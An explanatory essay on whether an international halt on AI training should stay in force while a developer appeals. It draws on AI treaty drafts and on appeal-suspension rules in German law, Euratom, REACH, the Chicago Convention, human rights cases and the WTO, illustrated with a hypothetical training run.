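# Whether an International Halt on AI Training Should Stay in Force During an Appeal

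## What happens to a training halt when someone appeals

An international halt on AI training would be a binding order from an international body requiring a developer, or a whole group of developers, to stop training. Several draft treaties would create a body with this power. A state or company that received such an order would often want to contest it, and an independent reviewer might need weeks or months to decide the case, during which training would either continue or remain halted.

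Other areas of law offer four ways to handle a halt during an appeal. The halt can lapse automatically when someone appeals, it can stay in force until the final ruling, a court can decide case by case, or the rule can depend on how urgent the danger was when the halt was ordered. No international halt on AI training exists as of December 2026, so most of the evidence has to come from courts and regulators in other fields.

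### Training runs, checkpoints and halts

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. To set the weights, computers feed the model a batch of data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat these steps an enormous number of times. This process is called a training run, and a frontier run is one meant to produce a model at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it, during the run or afterwards.

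During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Training can restart from a checkpoint after a hardware failure or a halt, so stopping a run does not destroy the work already done. It also leaves a partly trained model that someone could use as it is. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving an existing model, so a halt under their definition could also stop a developer from improving the checkpoint by those methods. Running the model (inference) is a different activity and would need different controls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that not training dangerous models costs far less than containing them once they exist.

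In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to train a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, using 10 million chip-days of computing. On day 60, the developer is ordered to stop. It has used 6 million chip-days, has a checkpoint from that day, and has 40 days of training left.

A run of this size would be very large by the standards of the treaty drafts, which mostly measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at an optimistic but realistic rate, would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would reach that total in under three hours and pass 8 × 10^26 FLOP by day 100. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, so the invented run could not lawfully begin under their draft without a special exemption. It fits better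 under a treaty that allows large runs to proceed under supervision until tests reveal a problem.

Evaluators would test a checkpoint of the model to see whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They would report the results to the issuing body, the international body with the power to order halts. If that body officially found that the capability had reached the level at which a halt applies, this would be a trigger finding, and a halt would follow.

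A finding that a model has triggered a halt will be easy to dispute, because the science of testing models is immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these tests and reports that small changes to a test's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and that no list of tests covers every way a model could do harm. It also relays an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can answer them might still be useless to a would-be bioterrorist. A developer on appeal would presumably make the latter point about its own model.

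A limit on computing power leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps partly because they prevent disputes over what qualitative language means, and a developer who contests such a cap mostly has to dispute the amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that another problem with capability limits is that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that holds up when developers have an incentive to get around them.

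The outcome of an appeal would also depend on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests convincing enough to do so. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty of their own, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. If tests on the day-60 checkpoint were inconclusive, the developer should win its appeal under Righetti's assumption but lose it under Miotti and Wasil's rule. Neither position settles whether training should stay halted during the review.

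### What an appeal suspends

An appeal here means a request that an independent reviewer annul or change the halt. It has suspensive effect if it stops the halt from operating until the reviewer has decided. If filing the appeal is enough to stop the halt, the rule is called automatic suspension. Interim relief is a temporary order that a court or reviewer makes, on request, for the period before its final ruling. International courts usually call such orders provisional measures.

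A court can override either starting rule by granting interim relief. If appeals suspend halts automatically, the issuing body can ask the court to keep the training stopped. If halts stay in force, the developer can ask for permission to continue. The starting rule therefore decides which side must go to court urgently and persuade the judge, and whether training can continue before the judge considers the request.

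Automatically suspending a halt when someone appeals avoids the harm of a wrongful halt, meaning one that the final ruling shows the issuing body should not have ordered. But it allows more wrongful continuation, which is training that goes on during the appeal although the halt was justified. Keeping the halt in force reduces wrongful continuation but accepts more harm from wrongful halts.

Suppose the developer in the invented run appeals on day 60, with 40 days of training left, and the reviewer takes 90 days to rule. If the appeal automatically suspends the halt, training ends on day 100 as planned, and the ruling on day 150 comes too late to stop it. If the halt stays in force, the developer waits until day 150 and, if it wins, finishes on day 190. The problem would be much milder if the reviewer could decide in 20 days, because at least 20 of the 40 days of training would still lie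 ahead under either rule.

An appeal can suspend either the contested measure, which here is the halt, or a ruling about that measure, and people often confuse the two. The difference becomes clear when there are two levels of review. Suppose a treaty's only provision on the subject is that an appeal suspends the decision under appeal. The developer appeals on day 60. The decision under appeal is the halt, so training resumes at once. On day 80 a tribunal annuls the halt, and the issuing body appeals to a higher chamber. The decision under appeal is now the tribunal's ruling, so the annulment is suspended, the halt comes back into force, and training stops with 20 days left to run. The provision that let the developer train for 20 days now prevents it from training for as long as the second appeal lasts, even though the only judges to have heard the case ruled in its favour.

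Anyone who borrows an appeal rule from another field has to check what it suspends. At the World Trade Organization, for example, an appeal keeps a ruling from taking effect, while the disputed trade measure stays in place during the appeal.

Suspension also does not help a party that needs a positive decision. Some drafts require approval before a training run may start. If the authority refuses and the developer appeals, suspending the refusal still leaves the developer without approval. Similarly, if a neighbouring state wants a halt and the issuing body declines to order one, suspending that decision does not impose a halt. Both the developer and the state would need interim relief, and a fairly bold form of it, since the court would have to grant provisionally what the authority had withheld.

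When a halt covers a whole class of training runs, its drafters also have to decide whether suspending it during an appeal frees every developer or only the one that appealed. Suppose the issuing body stops five developers at once and one appeals. Suspending the halt for that developer alone would give it a lead over four rivals that had accepted the order, and they would probably appeal within the week. If the halt were suspended for all five, one company's appeal could undo a collective halt.

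### What the treaty proposals provide

The most detailed draft, published in November 2025, is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. The draft has fifteen articles and would set up a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two states would form the Executive Council at first, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

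The power to halt training comes from Article IV, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. A state must report a supervised run in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computing it will use. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing before training starts. The technical body may demand checkpoints during the run. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run or a class of runs "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed".

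Scher and colleagues do not define "worrisome", and the order has no time limit. Although they prefer numerical caps, they base the power to stop a run midway on the kind of qualitative language that tends to cause disputes.

The nearest thing to a remedy is in Article III, which lets each member of the Executive Council veto decisions of the technical body. The wording seems broad enough to cover a pause. For a halted American or Chinese developer, a veto would be more useful than any appeal, because its government could end the pause immediately, without giving reasons or holding a hearing, and the technical body would have no recourse. A developer in France or Japan would have to depend on the American or Chinese government to use its veto on the developer's behalf.

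If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that counts as large, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, and again any member can block approval. Like an appeal, an expiry date can end a measure, but the authority has to win support to keep the measure, and the people affected can wait for it to lapse. Scher and colleagues do not apply an expiry date to pauses, so an order against one training run could last indefinitely, even though a lower threshold for the whole world would lapse in a month without approval.

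None of the fifteen articles provides for an appeal against a pause. Scher and colleagues also do not explain who could challenge one, before whom, by what deadline, or whether training could continue meanwhile. The pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe, so it would presumably stay in force during any challenge the parties improvised.

The dispute procedure in Article XI would not easily serve as an appeal process. It lets a state raise concerns about how the agreement is working, but it is mainly for complaints by one state about another, and companies have no standing. The other state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council helps to adjudicate. The adjudicators would be the same governments that oversee the technical body, so they would hardly be independent.

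Scher and colleagues consider interim periods only in connection with Article XII, which allows states, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions" against a dangerous AI project, from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The short deadlines in Article XI are there partly so that states will wait for a ruling before they act. But the text does not say whether a pause stays in force during an appeal. A government might believe that its appeal had suspended the pause and let the run continue in good faith, while another government could see the same run as an open violation and start considering Protective Actions. A sentence stating whether an appeal suspends a pause would remove this particular misunderstanding.

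*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads authority more widely. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. If the members cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, they vote. A government whose developer had to stop would need a majority of the council to lift the order, so an independent appeal is more valuable than it would be under a single-member veto.

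The power to pause in this draft's Article IV is nearly identical to the one in the Scher draft, but the article does contain one appeal. The agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run, and if it does not respond in that time, the run is approved. The agency may extend the deadline any number of times, but states may then appeal to the Director or the Executive Council against excessive delay. The article provides no similar appeal when the agency stops a run that is already under way.

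Scholefield and colleagues proposed another approach, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. It would set a computing threshold above which developers need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The invented 100-day run fits this scheme well, because crossing the threshold would lead to a halt only if the scrutiny found unacceptable risks.

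If a network of national institutes has the power to halt training and the British institute pauses a run in Britain, the developer may be able to appeal to a British court. That court would apply its ordinary rules on whether the pause stays in force during the appeal. A developer in another member country could get a different answer on the same evidence. A treaty that relies on national institutes would therefore need a common rule on suspension or a common court. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to train wherever appeals suspend halts.

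Work published in 2026 has mostly dealt with other parts of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements, but leaves out proposals that discuss only institutional design, which is where an appeals clause would normally appear. Finke comes closer by asking how limits on AI should be relaxed or ended, a question he observes has received little attention. He suggests a five-year agreement, extendable by two years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. But that process would review the whole regime, and a developer with 40 days of training left could not use it to challenge a single order.

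Finke would let a state withdraw from the treaty in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and the removal or disabling of the state's large chip clusters. Four months is three times as long as the hypothetical training run still needs, so withdrawal would be a poor way around a halt if appeals were quick. But if an appeal took a year, a government that could point to extraordinary circumstances would get its developer back to work sooner by leaving the treaty than by winning the appeal. Keeping halts in force during appeals would therefore give governments more reason to leave the longer appeals took.

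### Where matters stand in December 2026

All of these texts are proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that international schemes to govern computing power were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. It also found that they depended on technical mechanisms, such as cryptographic proof of what a chip has been used to train, that had not yet reached the necessary standard.

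In September 2026, the heads of rival AI firms, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, publicly agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). At the end of that month, six firms signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to the firms to police themselves.

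A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looks more like a trigger finding. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but doubts that companies will keep such promises, since whoever ignores them gains. He also asks whether the companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. An appeals procedure can't exist until someone answers that, because an appeal has to be against an authority's decision.

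The closest thing to a halt so far is a company restraining itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has voluntarily and unilaterally taken first steps towards following five principles, one of which is to pace the frontier. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic's steps require no finding that a trigger has been met and no order, so there is nothing to appeal. If the company decides that a step was a mistake, it can reverse it immediately.

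Amodei eventually wants binding rules, and has outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves and some control over the pace of frontier development. A national law like this seems more likely to come before an international treaty than after one. If it does, the first appeal against a training halt will probably go to a domestic judge, who will apply that country's existing rule on whether to suspend an order during an appeal.

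## The case for suspending the halt automatically

In Germany, an appeal normally suspends the order it contests, so that existing rule would help the developer. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy and the EU's chemicals regulation also make suspension automatic for at least some decisions, and the European Court of Human Rights requires it before certain deportations. These rules rest mostly on the idea that a right of review is worth little if the decision does its damage before the review ends.

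### Why let training continue

In the invented run, the developer wins its appeal on day 150, after a 90-day halt. It regains permission to train and still has its checkpoint. But its 100,000 chips could have done 9 million chip-days of work during the halt, and the run needed only 4 million more. Any rival that wasn't halted has also had three more months to make progress. If successful appeals usually ended this way, many developers wouldn't bother to appeal, and no reviewer would examine the issuing body's weaker findings against them.

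Automatic suspension also gives the issuing body a reason to hurry, because every week of delay allows another week of training that it considers dangerous. If the halt stayed in force, the body would lose little from a long appeal. With suspension, it will want to gather its evidence before it issues the order and submit it quickly afterwards. This pressure would be useful while the results of AI tests are so easy to dispute.

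Defenders of suspension can also argue, in line with Luca Righetti's view of the burden of proof, that whoever wants to stop a lawful activity should prove its case first. This argument better supports requiring good evidence before a halt than lifting one because somebody has appealed. In criminal law, a prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a judge can detain the suspect until the trial.

Governments might also join a treaty more readily if a disputed finding could not force them to halt training. With automatic suspension, a member would normally have to stop only after an independent reviewer had agreed with the issuing body. A government could defend that in its parliament more easily than stopping on the word of foreign inspectors. But each government also joins to restrain the others. The United States would presumably want American developers to be able to keep training during an appeal,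 but would be much less willing to let a Chinese developer do so.

### Germany's rule and its exceptions

Section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure is probably the best-developed version of the rule. Someone who receives a burdensome order can object to the authority that issued it or sue to have it annulled. Either step suspends the order, and the person need not show urgency or likely success. According to the *Legal Lexicon* of the law firm MTR Legal, the rule spares people the disadvantages of state action while their challenge is pending and secures the effective legal protection that the German constitution guarantees.

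The suspension normally lasts until no further appeal is possible. If the person challenging the order loses at first instance, the suspension ends three months after the deadline for submitting the grounds of the next appeal, unless the higher court extends it. A losing party therefore can't keep an order suspended through every level of court just by appealing again.

In Germany, a statute or an administrative order can lift the suspension, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO)*, a German political foundation's introduction to the code. Demands for taxes and other public charges stay in force, as do urgent measures by police officers. Parliament has added more exceptions in particular fields. For example, under section 75 of the Asylum Act, reproduced in LawEuro's *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, court actions suspend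 asylum decisions only in listed cases.

The exception that matters most for a training halt lets the authority itself order immediate enforcement if the public interest or the overriding interest of someone involved requires it. The authority must explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait. It can skip the explanation only for an emergency measure, such as one against an imminent danger to life or health. The law of the sea makes a comparable exception for emergency orders against seabed miners.

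Once the authority has ordered immediate enforcement, the person affected can ask a court to restore the suspension. In immigration cases, according to the law firm VISAGUARD, the court considers how likely the main challenge is to succeed and how strong the applicant's interest in staying in the country is. If the court restores the suspension, the authority must reverse any enforcement as far as possible, according to MTR Legal. If the court refuses, the order remains enforceable.

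Under this rule, the issuing body would probably order immediate enforcement of nearly every halt. German courts require the authority to show a need for speed beyond its reasons for the order, but they accept that the two can coincide when the order is meant to prevent danger, as a halt almost always would be. The developer would then have to go to court first, just as it would if halts stayed in force from the start. It would still benefit from the rule, because the issuing body would have to explain in writing why a run with 40 days left could not continue during the review.

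The code also has a newer rule for large infrastructure projects that would be worth borrowing. According to the translation on Legislationline, a court weighing the consequences of enforcement in these cases should as a rule restore the suspension only for particular measures within the contested decision. The aim is to hold back the measures that threaten irreversible disadvantages and let the rest go ahead. A court reviewing a training halt could similarly let the run continue up to a fixed amount of computing, or without the biological data that worried the evaluators.

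### Nuclear sanctions and chemical tests

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 makes the European Commission responsible for checking that nuclear operators do not divert their material. Article 83 lets the Commission punish an operator that breaks the rules. The mildest sanction is a warning. The Commission can also withdraw financial or technical help, put the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

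Court actions under the Euratom Treaty do not normally suspend the decision they contest, but Article 83(2) makes an exception for these sanctions. The action suspends the sanction until the Court of Justice rules, unless the Court orders immediate enforcement at the request of the Commission or a member state concerned. This rule would protect a developer much better than the German one, because the Commission has to persuade the Court to lift the suspension, whereas a German authority can lift it itself.

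The Commission used its power in August 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany, after an unreported shipment of enriched uranium to the United States. It ordered four months of outside administration. The company challenged the decision in case C-308/90, and the Court dismissed the challenge in January 1993. The case therefore lasted several times longer than the sanction could.

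A punishment can still work after a delay of that kind, because four months of outside administration last just as long if they start two years late. But if an appeal suspended a halt, a training run with 40 days left would finish long before the ruling. The Euratom rule would therefore suit a fine for breaking an AI treaty better than an order to stop training.

Suspending a nuclear sanction leaves the Commission's inspections in place, and an AI treaty could do the same. It could require a developer that keeps training during its appeal to admit inspectors to the data centre and hand over a checkpoint every few days. This would reduce the danger only if the inspectors could act on what they found. If they could only ask for a second halt, the developer could presumably appeal against that too and keep training.

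The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, gives companies even firmer protection. Under Article 91(2), an appeal to the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency suspends the agency's decision, and the regulation's appeal provisions give nobody the power to lift the suspension. Companies have three months to appeal. They mostly contest orders to supply more information about a chemical, which often means testing it on animals.

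Honeywell won such an appeal over a refrigerant for car air conditioning. The agency had asked for a 90-day inhalation study in rabbits. Honeywell appealed in 2011, and the Board annulled the request in April 2013. Without the suspension, Honeywell would probably have paid for the study and the rabbits would have died well before the Board ruled, too late for the ruling to prevent either.

Symrise, a German maker of fragrances and cosmetic ingredients, lost a similar appeal over homosalate, a sunscreen ingredient. It appealed in 2018, and the Board ruled in August 2020. Symrise did not have to carry out the contested tests during those two years, so the suspension delayed evidence about a possible hazard while people went on using homosalate.

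A halt is more like a ban on a chemical, though, than an order to test one, which is like an order to evaluate an AI model. The European Commission adopts restrictions on dangerous chemicals, and companies have to challenge them in the EU courts, where filing a case does not automatically suspend a restriction. So REACH lets companies put off producing evidence of danger while they appeal, but they have to obey a restriction while they contest it. A treaty on the same pattern would suspend an order for further evaluations during an appeal but leave a halt in force.

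### Article 86 of the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the closest international precedent, because a standing body, the Council of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes the decision and an independent court hears the appeal. Under Article 84, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, the Council decides disputes about the Convention that states have failed to settle by negotiation. A state can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has taken over this role from the Permanent Court of International Justice. The state must notify the Council of its appeal within 60 days of receiving notice of the decision.

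Article 86 sets opposite rules for two kinds of decision. A Council decision on whether an international airline is operating in conformity with the Convention stays in effect unless it is reversed on appeal or the Council provides otherwise. On any other matter, the text that ICAO reproduces requires that an appealed decision "be suspended until the appeal is decided". Article 86 does not let the Council provide otherwise in these cases, and it gives no one else the power to lift the suspension.

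A supporter of automatic suspension could cite the general rule that an appeal suspends the Council's decision, but the exception for airlines is closer to the case of a training halt. An airline, like an AI developer, is an operator whose activity may put people at risk during an appeal. The exception also keeps in effect a decision that clears an airline, so its drafters were willing to let the Council's view of an operator stand until a court disagreed, and not only out of caution. The general rule would fit better if the body issuing the halt had found that a government had broken the treaty, for instance by hiding a chip cluster.

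Qatar's airspace dispute shows how the general rule works in practice. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar brought the dispute to the ICAO Council on 30 October 2017, and its neighbours objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. In one of the two parallel cases, the Council ruled on 29 June 2018 and the neighbours appealed five days later (ICJ, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, 2018).

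The appeals suspended the Council's ruling that it could hear the case, but the airspace closures stayed in force while Qatar waited. According to an order of the ICJ (2018), the appealing states wanted at least six months to prepare their first written pleading, and Qatar wanted a maximum of three. In March 2019 the ICJ ordered a second round of pleadings. On 14 July 2020 it rejected both appeals, just over two years after the neighbours filed them.

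The governments settled the dispute politically in January 2021, and the Council never ruled on whether the closures had been lawful. Automatic suspension had protected the states that closed their airspace and hurt the state that wanted to fly through it. An AI treaty that copied Article 86 could hurt a halted developer in the same way if the body that issued the halt appealed against a ruling that the reviewer had jurisdiction.

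A similar case is under way over Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which Iranian forces shot down in January 2020. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the Council, which ruled on Iran's preliminary objection. Iran's application to the ICJ (2025) is dated 17 April 2025, six days after the letter enclosing the Council's decision.

Russia's appeal over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 concerns a finding of responsibility. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands took the case to the ICAO Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law. The Council found against Russia in 2025, and its formal decision is dated 30 June. ICAO says this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

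Russia appealed on 18 September 2025 (Pezzano, 2026, *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*). Its Foreign Ministry said it contested the decision on every ground, including jurisdiction, the findings of fact and the procedure (AP, 2025). Article 86 has suspended the finding since the appeal.

The case still appears to be pending. In September 2026, five governments noted Russia's appeal but mentioned no ruling in the *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 5 November, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) that Russia intended to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that had blamed it. Later that month, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) that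 Russia was delaying the compensation proceedings.

For the families and the two governments, the suspension means a longer wait for a finding about something that happened in 2014. That delay harms them, but the finding was not preventing any ongoing danger. Suspending a halt for 14 months would let the hypothetical training run finish and give the developer more than a year to use or improve the model before the appeal was decided.

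The Convention also offers a little evidence on whether suspension makes states more willing to join. Its 193 members show that a nearly universal treaty can contain such a clause. But states joined for the sake of international air travel, and the Council took until 2025 to decide its first dispute on the merits. Foysal, in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, counts only five other proceedings at the ICJ over Council decisions, three of them decided, one discontinued and one pending. Governments considering membership therefore had little reason to think about Article 86, whereas a government that expected to train frontier models would read the equivalent clause in an AI treaty much more closely.

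### Investment awards in the UNCITRAL drafts

The most recent attempt to write an international rule on suspension during appeal comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), where governments are negotiating a permanent appellate tribunal for disputes between foreign investors and states. Most of these disputes now go to arbitrators, and no ordinary appeal court reviews their awards. Under Article 23 of the draft statute that UNCITRAL published in October 2025, once the registrar registers an appeal against an award, the award is no longer final and binding and nobody can enforce it. The article contains no procedure for enforcing an award before the appeal is decided.

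The draft limits this protection in several ways. The losing party has 120 days to appeal. The registrar must reject an appeal that is manifestly outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, so filing an appeal does not guarantee that enforcement is blocked. The judges should rule within 180 days of the parties' last submission, though this figure is still in brackets because governments have not agreed on it. If the judges need longer, they must give reasons and set a new date.

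Governments have found it harder to agree on whether an appeal should also stop a case that is still before the first tribunal. In April 2025, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2025), some delegates thought a suspension would save costs and avoid inconsistent rulings, while others warned that parties would use automatic suspension as a delaying tactic. The October draft leaves open whether the first tribunal "shall" or "may" grant a suspension when a party asks for one.

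Delegates also suggested that appeals against interim decisions need not suspend the main case. An expedited procedure could handle them, perhaps using only the evidence already on file. A similar procedure might suit appeals against a training halt, since the reviewer could start from the test results and checkpoint that the issuing body had used. It would work less well for a developer whose main complaint was that the evaluators had run the wrong tests.

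An investment award usually orders a state to pay money. An appeal by the state delays payment, but interest can cover at least part of the investor's loss. The law or permit decision that the investor complained about normally stays in force throughout. A halt on training corresponds to that law or decision, so the drafts give little support to suspending it. They would be a better model for a later award compensating a developer for a wrongful halt.

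Their deadlines do not suit a training halt either. Some delegates proposed giving the judges 120 days to rule, with a possible 30-day extension, but even that would be too slow for the hypothetical run. The rules are also not final. UNCITRAL's list of documents shows that delegates still had the October 2025 text before them at a meeting in Viet Nam in September 2026. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) schedules further work on the statute for January 2027 and gives March as the target for finalising the texts, if progress allows.

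### Deportation and irreversible harm

The European Court of Human Rights has made a careful case that measures must be reviewed before they do damage. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone with an arguable claim that a state has violated their rights. In Čonka v. Belgium (2002), a case about a Roma family deported from Belgium to Slovakia, the court held that a remedy is effective only if it can prevent measures whose effects are potentially irreversible.

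Belgian judges could already suspend a deportation on request, but the court did not consider this enough. A judge deciding in a hurry may wrongly refuse the request, and a later ruling in the person's favour may come too late. This is a serious objection to leaving suspension to a judge's discretion. In Gebremedhin v. France (2007), the court later required a remedy that automatically suspends deportation when there are substantial grounds for fearing that the person would face torture or ill-treatment afterwards.

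The court has kept the requirement narrow. In De Souza Ribeiro v. France (2012), the authorities in French Guiana deported a Brazilian man less than an hour after he applied to a court. The court held that his claim, which relied on the right to family life, did not require automatic suspension. France still lost, because it deported him without the real examination of his case that he was entitled to. In Khlaifia v. Italy (2016), the court did not require automatic suspension for people who complained of collective expulsion but did not allege that they risked death or ill-treatment.

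A halted developer would find it difficult to use this reasoning. Deportation threatens the person who appeals with harm that no court can undo, while the state only has to wait. A developer whose training is halted loses time and money but keeps its checkpoint. The people who might suffer irreversible harm are members of the public, if the model really can help someone build a biological weapon. Applied to them, the court's argument supports keeping the halt in force until the reviewer has ruled. The worry about hurried judges also supports the halt, since a judge who wrongly let the training continue might be unable to repair the mistake.

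The developer can reply that training a model for 40 more days does not kill anyone by itself, and that the issuing body might have only a weak reason to think the finished model would be dangerous. The Strasbourg court asks for substantial grounds too, so a bare assertion of catastrophic risk should not be enough to keep a halt in force. A small company might also go bankrupt during a long halt, which no later ruling would reverse. But the court did not require automatic suspension even when a family faced separation, so it seems unlikely to require it for a business.

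De Souza Ribeiro could still help a developer get a prompt hearing. The developer would not need the halt lifted while it waited, because a three-day halt would delay its training by roughly three days, whereas the applicant in that case could be put on a plane within an hour.

On the court's reasoning, if the issuing body also ordered the developer to delete its checkpoint, an appeal should automatically suspend the deletion, even if the halt itself remained in force. Deletion would destroy 6 million chip-days of work, and winning the appeal could not bring the weights back. The public would risk much less from a delay, as long as training stayed halted and the developer kept the weights in secure storage under inspection.

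## The case for keeping the halt in force

A halt can prevent dangerous training only while there is training left to do. If an appeal suspends the halt, the hypothetical run finishes before the ruling, and the halt protects nobody even if it was justified. The reviewer could still forbid the developer to release the model, but the finished weights would already exist and someone could steal them.

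Suspending the halt would also weaken the agreement between governments, because each stops its own developers on the understanding that the others will do the same.

### What rival states would do

Suppose the issuing body halts training runs by an American and a Chinese developer on the same day. If the American company can restart by filing an appeal, the Chinese government has to respond before anyone knows whether the appeal has merit. If it waited, its own developer would fall behind, so it would probably tell that developer to appeal too. Both runs would then finish without either government breaking the treaty.

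A 90-day appeal is long by the standards of AI competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, only about twice as long.

A government that did not want to join the race might try to stop its rival by force. Article XII of the Scher draft allows Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a state should first try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an approach to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews whether the action was justified.

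How long a worried government must wait for a ruling matters a great deal, because the actions it might take instead can include air strikes. Scher and colleagues modelled the dispute procedure in Article XI partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. They cut this to five, hoping that states would then wait for a ruling before acting, and suggest that even five may be too long. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

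This argument concerns accusations between states, but it applies even more strongly to appeals. A government that can barely wait five days for an explanation is unlikely to tolerate a rival training for 90 days. It can wait much more easily if the rival's chips are idle and inspectors are on site. Article XII also requires Protective Actions to end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. Inspectors could certify this only if the run stayed halted during the appeal.

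If an appeal automatically suspended the halt, Article XII would arguably not apply to the resumed training, because the article covers violations and the treaty's own appeal rule would permit the training. A neighbouring state that believed the run was dangerous would then have to wait until the appeal ended or break the treaty itself.

However, if a halt stays in force during an appeal, governments could also use it to hold back rivals. A government whose developers had fallen behind would benefit from a trigger finding against the leader. It could press the issuing body for one on weak evidence, knowing that the halt would last at least as long as the appeal. Trade disputes show how much a government can gain from a measure that is later ruled unlawful.

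### Contested measures at the World Trade Organization

A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, usually after 60 days, the complaining state can ask for a panel to hear the case. The other state can block the first request but not the second. Brazil made its first request on 24 November 2026, over extra American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, and the United States blocked it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil can ask again at a later meeting, but the procedure does not oblige the United States to stop charging the duties in the meantime.

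The panel then hears the case and writes a report, which either side can appeal. The report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, adopts it. If the losing state cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period", which can last more than a year, to change its measure. The winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs, only if the losing state misses that deadline.

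A contested measure can stay in force through every stage of a WTO dispute. WTO rules provide no interim relief, so a panel can't order a government to suspend a tariff while the case is under review. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) explains that remedies don't cover past harm and that the WTO authorises them only after the full appeal process. A government that withdraws an unlawful tariff by the deadline owes nothing for the period when it collected the tariff.

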